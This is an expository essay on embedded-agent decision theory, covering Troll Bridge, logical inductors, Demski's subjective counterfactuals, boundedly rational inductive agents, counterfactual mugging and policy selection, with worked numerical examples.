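According to Demski, an agent that explores and relies on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, seem to have learned that the bridge is safe, and then find the proof and stop crossing. He omits the derivation. If the agent explores on 1% of days and then tosses a coin to decide whether to cross, its average utility falls from about 0.99 to about 0.50 when it finds the proof. From then on, it crosses only when it explores, and the troll punishes every crossing, so the agent's new experience agrees with the proof.

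A troll that punishes exploration can also stop an agent from crossing when the agent learns by trial and error without any logical reasoning. Demski considers this a different problem, because such an agent will keep crossing forever if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, whereas the agents that fail Troll Bridge refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs.

### What a proof does to the market

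In the discussion of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski had earlier mentioned a proof that inductor-based agents end up refusing to cross. Another participant doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted the agent to cross. Appel pursued this question in *Passing Troll Bridge* and reached different answers for different inductors.

If the inductor raises a statement's price to 1 as soon as the deductive process proves it, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross. A rich trader can't prevent this, because no trader can keep the price of a proved statement below 1.

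The standard inductor lets prices rise more gradually, but Appel found a loophole that appears to make it fail too. The algorithm's budget limits reduce a trade only if it could lose too much money, and buying shares of a statement φ that already has a proof can't lose any. A trader with almost no money can therefore wait for the proof and then order as many shares as it can specify, possibly an enormous number. Its order outweighs all other orders, including the richest trader's.

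This is enough for an argument based on Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proved that crossing leads to an explosion. Some small trader would force the market's expected value for crossing to 0, so the agent would cross only to explore, and the troll would blow up the bridge each time. The statement would therefore be true if it were provable. Appel does not claim that this is a full proof that the standard inductor fails.

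The same loophole affects the choice between five and ten dollars. Appel says it invalidates a supposed proof that different logical inductors can settle on different bills. Like Garrabrant's example, that argument relies on a rich trader who keeps the agent away from the ten. But once PA proves what the ten is worth, a small trader can outbid the rich one. Even so, Appel strongly suspects that a suitable order of proofs could make any given logical inductor settle on either bill, which would bring the spurious proofs of the earlier theories back into a theory based on probabilities.

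Replacing proofs with learned probabilities therefore doesn't by itself fix the proof-based agent's fault. A logical inductor's prices still depend on which proofs exist, and if they follow those proofs closely enough, the agent refuses to cross the bridge for the same reason the proof-based agent does. In Eisenstat's repair of the five-and-ten example, pricing proved statements exactly makes the agent take the ten, but it probably also makes the agent refuse to cross the bridge.

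### Limiting how far a proof can move prices

Appel also constructed a modified inductor that seems to get the agent across the bridge. It limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell in one day. Each fixed-budget copy of a trader can trade at most one share for every dollar it would have left in its worst plausible world. If a copy started with $5 and may already have lost $2, the rule cuts an order for 300 shares to 3, even if PA has proved the statement and the purchase carries no risk.

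A small trader who learns of a proof can now move the price only a little. Appel then adds a rich trader, the enforcer, who buys conditional contracts that pay out if crossing yields a high utility. The enforcer works as follows:

- It starts buying when one of these contracts costs less than 51 cents, and buys more as the price falls. It would spend all its money by the time the price reached 50.5 cents.
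- As long as it has money left, the agent's expectation for crossing therefore stays above 0.505.
- It becomes active only once the expectation for staying has settled within 0.005 of the true value, 0.5. From then on, crossing always looks better.

The agent therefore crosses, and it gets 1 except when it explores. The enforcer usually receives $1 for a contract that cost about 51 cents, so it gains nearly 50 cents per contract on average. The traders who sold the contracts lose the same amount, which leaves them less to trade with later.

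These traders could defeat the enforcer only if their combined trading limit rose above its own. Their limit starts at no more than about 7 shares, while the designer can give the enforcer any amount of starting money. Appel did not prove that the traders never catch up, but was "extremely confident" that a suitable theorem exists, since a gambler who keeps playing at bad odds against a much richer opponent will very probably never catch up. The argument also makes a simplifying assumption about how the traders value unsettled contracts, and assumes that the deductive process doesn't report explosions disproportionately often. If all this holds, giving the enforcer enough money brings the probability that the agent crosses on every later day, except when it explores, as close to 1 as the designer wants.

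The argument from Löb's theorem then fails, because one can no longer show that if the statement "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. Even if PA proved the statement, the enforcer would keep the market from accepting it, the agent would cross by choice, and the bridge would hold.

The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because the price of a proved statement may approach 1 so slowly that an efficient trader can exploit the gap by increasing its bets very quickly. Still, Appel reports that every theorem Garrabrant and colleagues proved about logical inductors also holds for the modified market. The traders in their proofs rarely need to exceed the new limit, and one can adapt the few that do.

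Appel calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects that a real solution won't need exploration. The enforcer resembles the rich trader in Garrabrant's example, except that its designer gave it a belief that happens to lead to a good result. Someone who did not already know that the agent should cross would have no reason to include the enforcer.

Demski has a different objection to this kind of solution, in which an agent reasons logically "but with some looseness". A market that ignores a proof offers traders a risk-free profit, and every principle of good reasoning seems to favour correcting this. Yet the correction makes the agent's decisions much worse. Unless a principle explains why the agent should be loose here and strict elsewhere, the looseness looks like an exception made to get the right answer.

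### Is the agent wrong to refuse?

Gurkenglas, a reader of Demski's post, thought the proof-based agent's reasoning against crossing was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the troll will blow up the bridge.

Demski replied with an example from chess. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would spoil the following moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. She should instead work out where the move leads before using it to judge how well she plays. Gurkenglas answered that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to avoid moves that are risky on a bad day. Demski conceded this and maintained only that a player should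 not expect to blunder after a move if that expectation is her sole reason for calling the move foolish.

He also conceded that the proof-based agent might be more like the sensible player than the foolish one, since it can't prove the bridge safe and so has an independent reason to stay. But this defence does not apply to the agent with probabilities, which can take risks. Its certainty that the bridge will explode rests only on the circular proof.

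Another commenter distinguished between an onlooker and the agent. An onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent, however, is deciding what to do and should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed, but some defenders of proof-based decision theory told him that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think its action controls whether PA is consistent. He considers this the crux of the dispute over the proof-based version. If the defenders are right, the agent makes no mistake and the problem is unfair.

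Another objection is that nobody will ever meet such a troll. One commenter suspected that the difficulty arises only because formal logic is brittle, since a few small errors invalidate a proof and no real agent has perfectly consistent beliefs from which to derive one. Demski replied that the problem arises for any agent whose expectations respect logic, including agents that mostly use probabilities. He doesn't claim that such cases are common, and he allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, so that any agent will be vulnerable to reasoning of this kind. He thinks the purpose of an outlandish example is to show what a theory of counterfactuals implies when a realistic case would be too complicated to work out.

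If the example does count, provability-based theories face a dilemma. In Demski's examples, the proof of disaster depends on some version of the chicken rule, but dropping the rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

### Counterfactuals that don't have to follow proofs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes to separate what would happen if the agent acted from what provably follows if it does. He calls this the subjective theory of counterfactuals and compares it to probability theory, whose inventors would have made no progress if they had first tried to find the one correct probability for every event. They needed only rules of coherence, such as that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. He argues that people have likewise spent too long looking for the objectively correct counterfactuals and should ask which ones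 a rational agent may hold.

The most permissive version adds a new expression, C(A|B), which means roughly "if B happened, A would happen". Its only essential rule is that if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true. This rule requires counterfactuals about the action the agent takes to be correct, but leaves those about other actions largely unconstrained. The agent takes the action with the best counterfactual result, without a chicken rule or forced exploration.

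Such an agent can cross the bridge. Suppose it believes that crossing would yield 10 and staying would yield 0. It can keep this belief even under the assumption that PA proves C, so it may still cross for a good reason and get 10. C therefore no longer follows from the assumption that C is provable, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

But Demski rejects the permissive version because he thinks any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book. He wants the two to agree in situations that really occur, but to be free to differ inside a hypothetical argument like the one about the bridge. The agent would therefore have to learn its counterfactuals from experience instead of calculating them from conditional probabilities.

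Demski illustrates the difficulty with a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold $1 and up to $10. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. A "physical" hypothesis says that taking one box would yield 10p and taking two would yield 10p + 1, while a "logical" hypothesis says 10 and 1. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets 10. A conditional contract on taking two boxes would now be void, but a share in the counterfactual stays in the market. If most of the money backs the physical hypothesis, the share's price now implies that two boxes would have yielded 11. Traders who bet on 1 probably lose money, although they were right. Demski could not find a way for them to win, but he left the question open.

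Demski therefore considered a new conditional contract, which would be void if the agent didn't act but wouldn't respond to proofs in the usual way. At present, such a contract consists of two separate trades, and a proof that crossing yields −10 changes their prices. If traders could buy only the whole contract, a trader who relied on the proof would make money only if the agent crossed and got −10, which doesn't happen. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack". He had not yet constructed an agent that meets all his requirements, so the theory remains a research programme.

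One commenter asked how the counterfactuals would be worked out. If they come from some system X, a troll could blow up the bridge whenever X is inconsistent, and if X is enough like PA, the original proof could be repeated inside X. Demski answered that his counterfactuals would obey too few rules for that proof to work, but he called the concern serious. A market that starts without any logic may come to trust something like PA, and even under his proposal, an unlucky distribution of money among the traders could lead the agent to refuse to cross. He aimed only to make crossing permissible for a rational agent, not to guarantee it.

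The commenter thought that this puts the answer into the agent's starting beliefs. An agent that starts out believing that crossing yields 10 will cross and be proved right, but another may start out believing that it yields −10 and never learn that it's wrong. Demski expects an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly to test it whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations keep disagreeing, because the information would be valuable. He limits this claim to agents that aren't worried about traps, and the bridge is a trap because it may explode with the agent on it.

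## Judging strategies by the rewards they promise and deliver

Demski's counterfactuals are still expectations about actions that the agent may never take. In the theory of bounded inductive rationality, which he developed with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, an agent doesn't need such expectations. It faces an endless series of decisions, tries strategies that promise high rewards, and stops trusting those that don't deliver them.

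Oesterheld and colleagues motivate the theory with an offer that a logically omniscient agent can't handle. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic agent knows every logical fact and takes whichever option it knows to be worth more. If it were going to take the first option, it would know the second is worth 1 and take that instead. If it were going to take the second, it would know the second is worth 0 and take the first, so no such agent can exist. The new theory counts only rewards that the agent receives, and an agent that takes the second option always receives 0.

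### The criterion

On each round t, the agent sees a finite list of options, takes one, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the other options. The list can change from round to round and depend on the agent's earlier choices, but the agent tries to do well only on the current round.

With each choice, the agent also gives an estimate eₜ of its reward. A hypothesis has the same form: it recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The theory is relative to a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that need at most about t² steps on round t. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

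- No overestimation: the sum of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds, divided by T, has a limit of at most 0 as T grows, or at least eventually stays below any positive number.
- Coverage: suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds. The agent must then have a set of test rounds on which it took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The record of the hypothesis is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the test rounds so far. On the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis, meaning that its estimate is below the promise, this record must fall without limit.

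A single test lowers the record by at most 1, so the agent has to test such a hypothesis infinitely often. It does not have to test a hypothesis that outpromises it only finitely many times.

An agent that always takes the five-dollar bill and estimates 0 never overestimates, so it satisfies the first condition. If a hypothesis recommends the ten-dollar bill and promises 10, its record never falls, because it delivers 10 whenever the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on estimates at least 10. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then receive 10 on average, so it takes the ten-dollar bill on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

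In Garrabrant's example, a rich trader kept the agent away from the ten by betting that the ten was worthless. No hypothesis can do this to a BRIA, because a hypothesis cannot lower what another hypothesis promises for the ten. It can promise a lot for the five, but then the agent will test it.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by giving each hypothesis some money and holding an auction on every round.

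1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up without limit over time, while the total given to all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, must shrink to zero. If there are finitely many hypotheses, giving each one an allowance of 1/t on round t meets both conditions.

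Suppose the agent chooses repeatedly between five and ten dollars. Hypothesis H recommends the ten and promises 10. Hypothesis B recommends the five and promises 12. Each starts with $12 and receives an allowance of 1/t dollars on round t. (Dividing every amount by 12 brings the rewards and promises into the range from 0 to 1.)

| Round | Bid of H | Bid of B | The agent takes | B's money afterwards |
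|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | the five | 6.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.00 | the ten | 6.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.50 | the ten | 6.83 |
| 83 | 10 | 9.99 | the ten | 10.002 |
| 84 | 10 | 10.002 | the five | 5.01 |
| 85 | 10 | 5.01 | the ten | 5.02 |

B loses $7 on the first round and then needs 82 more rounds of allowances before it can outbid H again. It wins for the third time around round 12,400, and each later win comes about 148 times as late as the one before. After three wins, its record is 3 × (5 − 12) = −21 dollars. By then the agent has earned $15 less than it would have by always taking the ten, or about a tenth of a cent less per round.

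If B recommended the ten and promised 12, it would bid 12, 11, 10.50, 10.33 and so on, and win every time. The agent would always take the ten, and its estimate would fall towards 10.

The auction satisfies the first condition because no hypothesis can spend money it doesn't have. In total, the bids can therefore exceed the rewards by at most the starting money plus the allowances, which is negligible per round in the long run. For the second condition, suppose a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate. If it stopped winning, it would save its allowances until it could afford to bid its full promise, and then it would win. So it wins infinitely often, and whenever it loses an auction despite its higher promise, it must have lost nearly all its allowances on earlier tests.

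The agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. If they take at most about g(t) steps on round t, the agent can run in g(t) × q(t) steps, where q grows as slowly as one likes. g(t) steps alone are not enough if the agent often has several options and an estimate below 1, because a hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis.

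### Why the hypotheses make promises

Researchers who study bandit problems usually judge a learner by its regret, the difference between the reward of the best available option and the reward it received. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which this standard favours the wrong behaviour. If the agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box yields 1/4 + p/2 and taking both yields p/4 more. An agent that always takes both boxes receives 0.25 and has no regret. An agent that always takes one receives 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because taking both would have yielded 1.

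Low regret may also be impossible to achieve. Every deterministic agent has high regret in the offer that pays 1 for the option the agent doesn't take. An agent could avoid high regret by using random numbers that are independent of the environment. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents almost always have such numbers in practice, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on them. An agent in a deterministic automaton would have only numbers that look random.

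A simpler theory would tell the agent to follow whichever policy has brought higher rewards when tested. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 on odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 on even rounds. Policy X always takes the larger number. Policy Y takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent happens to test X on odd rounds and Y on even ones, X averages 0.4 and Y averages 0.6, although X does at least as well on every round and better on even ones. Promises remove this bias because X can promise 0.4 on odd rounds and 0.9 on even ones, and deliver those rewards whenever the agent tests it. A BRIA that covers X therefore learns to take the 0.9.

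### What the agent learns to earn

Suppose that on each round a fast program can identify an option and calculate a minimum reward Lₜ that it guarantees. If a BRIA covers all fast hypotheses, its long-run average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. So nobody can keep draining money from it when it has a safe alternative. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box guarantees the million, so the agent learns to take one box.

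This result doesn't help in Garrabrant's version, where the reward for taking the five depends on the inductor's prediction, so taking it guarantees very little.

A similar result holds for lotteries. If the payoffs are independent random draws and a fast program can identify each lottery and calculate its mean, the agent's long-run average reward is almost surely at least the average of those means. The agent may do better if other options pay more.

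The payoffs can be pseudorandom instead of truly random. Suppose the agent can take either a sure amount xₜ or the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ. Consider hypotheses that recommend the digit and promise 0.49, 0.499 and so on. If the digits are 1 half the time on the test rounds, these hypotheses earn more than they promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually reach nearly 0.5. It learns to take the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the sure amount when xₜ is above 0.5. This result requires the digits to be pseudorandom relative to every rule computable in the agent's running time, because the agent's own choice of test rounds is such a rule.

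Under the same condition, the agent at the two doors learns to earn at least $9.50 on average. A hypothesis that recommends the left door and promises $9.49 makes a small profit from its tests. The agent doesn't need a probability for what lies behind a door it doesn't open. All of these results concern the limit, so the agent may choose badly at first.

### Games between such agents

Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the present round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, as game theorists call a result that many different outcomes are possible. A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee with a fixed move, whatever the other player does. For any joint pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin values, there are two BRIAs whose long-run play comes as close to that pattern as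 one likes. Conversely, any two BRIAs whose hypotheses include at least the simplest programs receive at least their maximin values on average.

With the payoffs used earlier, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so cooperation is possible. Roughly, the proof has both players cooperate on most rounds and always estimate 1.5. On a few rounds, which they choose jointly and no hypothesis can predict, one player tries out a move while the other defects. The first player uses only these rounds to test hypotheses that promise more than 1.5. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 receives 1 each time, so its record falls and the player may reject it.

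The hypothesis would have received 3 on an ordinary round. Cooperation survives because the players test defection only when it fails, which the criterion allows, but the criterion also allows much worse outcomes. If the players cooperate on 1% of rounds and both defect on the rest, each receives 1.01 on average, which is enough for the theorem. Oesterheld said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that the problem of choosing among equilibria arises more directly in building learning agents than in using game theory to describe people. The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but two separately built agents may never reach it.

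### Compared with a logical inductor

Unlike the theory of logical inductors, the theory of BRIAs doesn't assume a formal language or a deductive process that reveals theorems. Individual hypotheses may search for proofs, but the agent gives proofs no special weight. At the troll's bridge, a hypothesis that has found the proof of disaster can recommend staying and promise 0. But another hypothesis can promise 10 for crossing, and it will win if the bridge holds when that hypothesis is tested. A troll that punishes exploration could still mislead such an agent.

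Logical inductors and BRIAs also have different guarantees. Garrabrant and four co-authors acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that their inductor is not a decision-making algorithm and doesn't "think about what to think about". They also find it unclear whether an inductor has good beliefs about counterpossibilities. A BRIA does make decisions, and its guarantees concern the rewards it earns. But it lacks the inductor's coherence, so its estimates for a bet on φ and a bet on "φ or ψ" need not be consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether strengthening the criterion could ensure this consistency. They conjecture that logical inductors that explore pseudorandomly could be used to build BRIAs.

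A logical inductor can test a trader without the agent doing anything, because the deductive process settles bets on theorems whatever the agent does. A BRIA can test a hypothesis only by doing what it recommends. The test in the example cost only $15, but the theory doesn't protect the agent from the traps that make exploration dangerous. Suppose that an option pays 1 today and leaves the agent with only worthless options from then on. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 1 delivers what it promised, and the later losses don't count against it.

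### Repeated decisions for a pattern of cells

An agent in Life could use this theory without locating itself in the grid. Its designer would connect its options to outgoing signals and its reward to an incoming one. If a distant copy of the agent affected the reward, hypotheses that accounted for the copy would promise and deliver higher rewards than those that ignored it, even if nobody could identify the copy's cells.

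The rounds don't have to resemble each other closely, since a hypothesis can promise 0 whenever it has nothing useful to recommend. But some regularity must recur, and a fast program must be able to exploit it. If gliders on the lower path usually arrive, the agent will try that path and learn that it is good, whereas an agent relying on a market in conditional contracts might never learn this.

An endless series of rounds is harder to provide. The agent has to track more and more hypotheses, which takes ever more memory, so a computer of fixed size cannot satisfy the criterion for an infinite class of hypotheses. Only a pattern that grows for ever in an infinite grid could do so, and a stray glider may destroy it. The agent must also receive the reward. If its utility depends on the state of a distant cell after a million steps, and it decides only once, it has no record by which to judge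 any hypothesis. The criterion permits any behaviour over a finite number of rounds.

### Learning from repetition or from analogy

Researchers disagree about whether a theory of choice should rest on repetition. In *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Finnveden (2019) warned that knowing the right answers to toy problems such as Newcomb's is only a beginning, because no formal theory yet yields all of them. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who approaches the subject through learning theory, called the usual method of assuming a model of the world and then working out how to choose confused, because a realistic agent has to learn its model. She argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will learn to take one box, because that earns more money.

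That depends on the predictor. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Oesterheld, Skalse and their co-authors prove that an algorithm that learns the value of each action can settle on a policy only if the actions it chooses are optimal given that policy. If the predictor responds to the agent's probability of taking one box, as in the example about regret, taking two boxes pays more even when that probability is 1, so the algorithm can't settle on one box. Kosoy's claim holds when the predictor foresees each actual choice, and she noted that a predictor who responds to probabilities makes the problem harder.

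For blackmail like that in the scandal example, she proposed that agents learn incomplete models, which predict some things and leave others open. With the earlier numbers, one such model gives a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million whatever the agent does, so refusing to pay guarantees an average loss of no more than $0.6 million. In another model, paying prevents the scandal. This model also fits everything the agent sees, but it doesn't predict whether a demand will arrive, so it leaves open a loss of $150 million every time. The agent follows the model with the better guarantee and refuses to pay.

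Demski agreed that learning can't be separated from choosing, but pointed out that an agent based on logical induction has no well-defined history to learn from. It generalises from any sufficiently similar situation within logic, including situations it has never met. He asked about a predictor that is much slower than the agent but can read its code. If the agent expects no further problems of this kind, so that taking one box can't earn it anything later, it may take both, and the predictor can predict this. An agent that would predictably take one box gets more, even if it faces the problem only once.

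Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. The agent might have met many predictors before, but then it has learned from repetition after all. She also doubted that slow predictors make a fair test. She said the extreme case of such a predictor is a single line of code that always defects, with the comment "I am defecting only because I know you will defect."

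Demski accepted that an agent should ignore a predictor that weak. For less extreme cases, he suggested that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems of the same kind, sampled at random. The agent could learn from these that deciding early sometimes gives a better result, because a slow predictor can follow only the early part of its reasoning. Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described a learner that would reach the same behaviour over many rounds. It would learn that the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and runs no program that takes too much computation for the predictor to simulate.

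In a related exchange about chess, Demski thought that an agent that understands the rules should become good at the game by thinking, without a designer making it play thousands of games. Kosoy replied that the agent still needs a series of experiences to learn the rules. Demski had never denied this. He claimed only that such a series could be enough to learn the rules but not to learn to play well.

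The two positions are compatible on this point, and a pattern in Life with only one decision to make would need both kinds of learning. It could judge hypotheses by the rewards they deliver in small simulated grids. But unlike the rules of chess, which determine what counts as a practice game, Life's rule doesn't determine which grids resemble the agent's own situation. Demski held that an agent must work out such resemblances for itself, since a designer who supplies the series of similar cases has already interpreted the problem for it.

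## Acting as if a computation's result were not yet known

An agent that decides early, so that a slow predictor can follow its reasoning, does without facts it could have used. Ignoring such facts can benefit the agent even when learning them takes no effort. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

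If the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent following causal or evidential decision theory refuses. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A UDT agent evaluates policies as of before the toss, so it pays. An agent that refuses would have wanted, before the toss, to bind itself to pay. Garrabrant calls this kind of conflict a failure of reflective stability, because it gives the agent a reason to replace its own decision theory.

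Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit is in the same position as an agent before the coin toss. If it then calculates that the digit is even, it also knows that the digit could not have been odd. Proofs don't help, because if PA proves that the digit is even, it also proves that paying loses $10 and refusing loses nothing. A proof-based agent that finds these proofs therefore refuses.

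In a cellular automaton, the result of every coin toss is the state of some cell at some step, which an agent that knows the rule and the starting state could in principle compute. Such an agent can be updateless only if it can be updateless about computations.

### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant's second obstacle is a problem of this kind. Each day, the agent takes 5 or 10, and a bit b is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows b. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't know b. The utility is

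U = (A + 100 × b × q)/1000,

where q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the five if b = 0. The agent therefore gets a large reward when b = 1, provided that the predictor expects it to take the five when b = 0.

In the formal version, the agent and the predictor each have a logical inductor. The bits are the truth values of statements that PA leaves open, and independent random draws determine them. The agent's inductor learns each bit in time for the decision, while the predictor's learns it much later. However, the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it either value of b. Ignoring exploration, the four possible policies have these results:

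| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the five | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the five only if b = 0 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take the five only if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The agent that compares conditional expectations and explores settles on always taking the ten. When b = 0, the prediction doesn't affect the utility, so the ten is worth 0.005 more. When b = 1, the utility depends on what the agent would have done with the other bit, which today's action doesn't influence, so the ten is again worth 0.005 more. The agent's trials confirm both comparisons.

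Unlike in the earlier example with a predictor of equal power, a stronger predictor doesn't help here, because the difficulty comes from what the agent knows. If the agent didn't know b, it would expect (5 + 50)/1000 = 0.055 from taking the five and 0.010 from taking the ten, so it would take the five. Learning b reduces what it gets by an average of 0.045 a day.

Garrabrant concedes the example may look contrived but thinks the phenomenon is common. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though this hurts her socially, so that a refusal reveals nothing when she does have one. He says poker is all about this.

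A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by not updating on b. It would compare the four policies using its prior, which gives each value of b a probability of 1/2, and choose the one that averages 0.0575.

A logical inductor has no usable prior to go back to. Its prices on a given day result from trading, and in general one can't obtain them by conditioning an earlier probability distribution on the theorems that have appeared since. Earlier prices exist, but the logical induction criterion allows any finite number of them to be almost anything.

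Suppose an agent uses such early prices in the mugging with the digit of pi. If the price of "the digit is even" is p, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − p) − 10p = 100 − 110p dollars, which is positive only if p is below 10/11, or about 0.91. The agent would therefore refuse to pay at an early price of 0.95, which may reflect only the initial distribution of money among the traders.

### A prior that already contains the digits

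Researchers tried to use universal inductors as the missing prior. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that never sees theorems and whose prices obey the laws of probability every day. *Doubts about Updatelessness* explains that conditioning it on the theorems of PA produces something that behaves like a logical inductor for PA. It therefore seemed that an agent could use the unconditioned probabilities to choose a response to every possible output of its theorem prover, and then give the response it had chosen for the actual output.

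The attempt failed because a universal inductor lacks the required kind of uncertainty about the results of computations. Its uncertainty is about which theory, or which infinite sequence of bits, it is dealing with. For example, a short program generates the binary digits of pi, so the inductor gives their sequence a positive probability from the start. After a long enough initial stretch of digits, it assigns nearly all of the remaining probability to the true continuation.

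Suppose the predictor uses a very distant binary digit of pi. A policy of paying gains $2 if the digit is 1 and loses $1 if it is 0. A universal inductor given enough earlier digits might assign the true value a probability of 0.999. The expected value of paying is then about $2 if the digit is 1 and about -$1 if it is 0. The inductor therefore adopts the policy only if the digit is 1, in effect updating on a digit it has not been given.

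The apparent advantage of this over being updateless, that the agent collects the reward and never pays, depends on how the predictor works out what the agent would do if the digit were different. The inductor's traders calculate digits of pi by every efficient method, including encrypted programs and programs that check themselves for tampering. To change the digit consistently, the predictor would have to change everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics.

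The predictor might instead change only the calculations it recognises. Two inductors that both know the digit is 1 could then get different results. In one, the predictor changes the traders' calculations so that they give a 0, so the agent would refuse and gets nothing. In the other, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations the predictor doesn't recognise. They still calculate a 1, so the agent would pay and gets the reward. The post concludes that the problem is unfair because it rewards how an agent thinks instead of what it does. reavowed's proposal to replace the subprograms of a Life grid raised a similar question about which parts of a computation to replace.

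This objection is weaker against a predictor that hasn't calculated the digit, because that predictor only has to predict an agent that may know more than it does, not imagine different mathematics.

### Letting an earlier stage choose the policy

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes the method that *Predictable Exploration* proposed for trying out policies and uses it as a substitute for a prior. To decide on day n, the agent uses the inductor's prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to pick the policy with the highest expected utility from a finite list. It then applies that policy to the prices of day n.

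In the mugging with the digit of pi, the early stage can't calculate the digit. If its price for "even" is near 0.50, it chooses the policy of paying, and the agent follows that policy even after it learns the digit. Similarly, if the early stage doesn't know Garrabrant's bit, it can choose to take the five only when b = 0. The agent still benefits from thinking longer, since the policy can use everything in the later prices.

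The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too fast. When the list has many new policies, the one that looks best may just be the one whose value the market overestimates most. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can profit by betting against the top policies as a group, which corrects the estimates.

Policy selection also handles the scandal example. The agent chooses its policy at the early stage, before any demand arrives, when the chance of a scandal is the same for every policy, so it learns to refuse.

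### A strong agent and a weak predictor

More computing power can hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. If the agent can simulate the predictor, it learns what the second box contains before it chooses, and taking the first box as well then seems to add a free $1,000. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits this problem, called "agent simulates predictor", to Gary Drescher and a formal version to Slepnev. Slepnev's version uses two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that PA is sound.

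Suppose the agent is a version of modal UDT that considers all proofs in PA, while the predictor searches only ZFC proofs up to some large length. The predictor fills the second box if it proves that the agent will take only that box.

1. The predictor's search is limited, so PA can prove how it ends and therefore what is in the box.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. That is the best outcome, so the agent takes both.
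3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000. Since PA is sound, it proves nothing better about either action, so the agent again takes both.
4. ZFC can prove all of this briefly, because it proves that PA is sound. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. If the agent and the predictor exchange search methods, the agent does better. The agent now searches only ZFC proofs up to the maximum length, while the predictor considers all PA proofs. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly if PA proves that it will. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, it finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box. Because the agent's search is finite, PA proves that it takes one box, so the predictor fills the box.

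One commenter pointed out that in the failed case PA can't prove that the predictor's proof system is consistent, so taking both boxes might be justified. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves it would get nothing by taking one box.

With logical inductors, the difference in proof systems disappears, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the stronger system. The agent and the predictor then differ only in how long they can run the inductor. Suppose the agent can run it to day 1,000,000 and the predictor only to day 1,000. If the agent chooses its policy on day 10,000, it already knows what is in the box, but on day 100 it doesn't, and the predictor has time to repeat the choice and respond to it. If the prices on day 100 are sensible, the agent picks the policy of taking one box and finds the million there.

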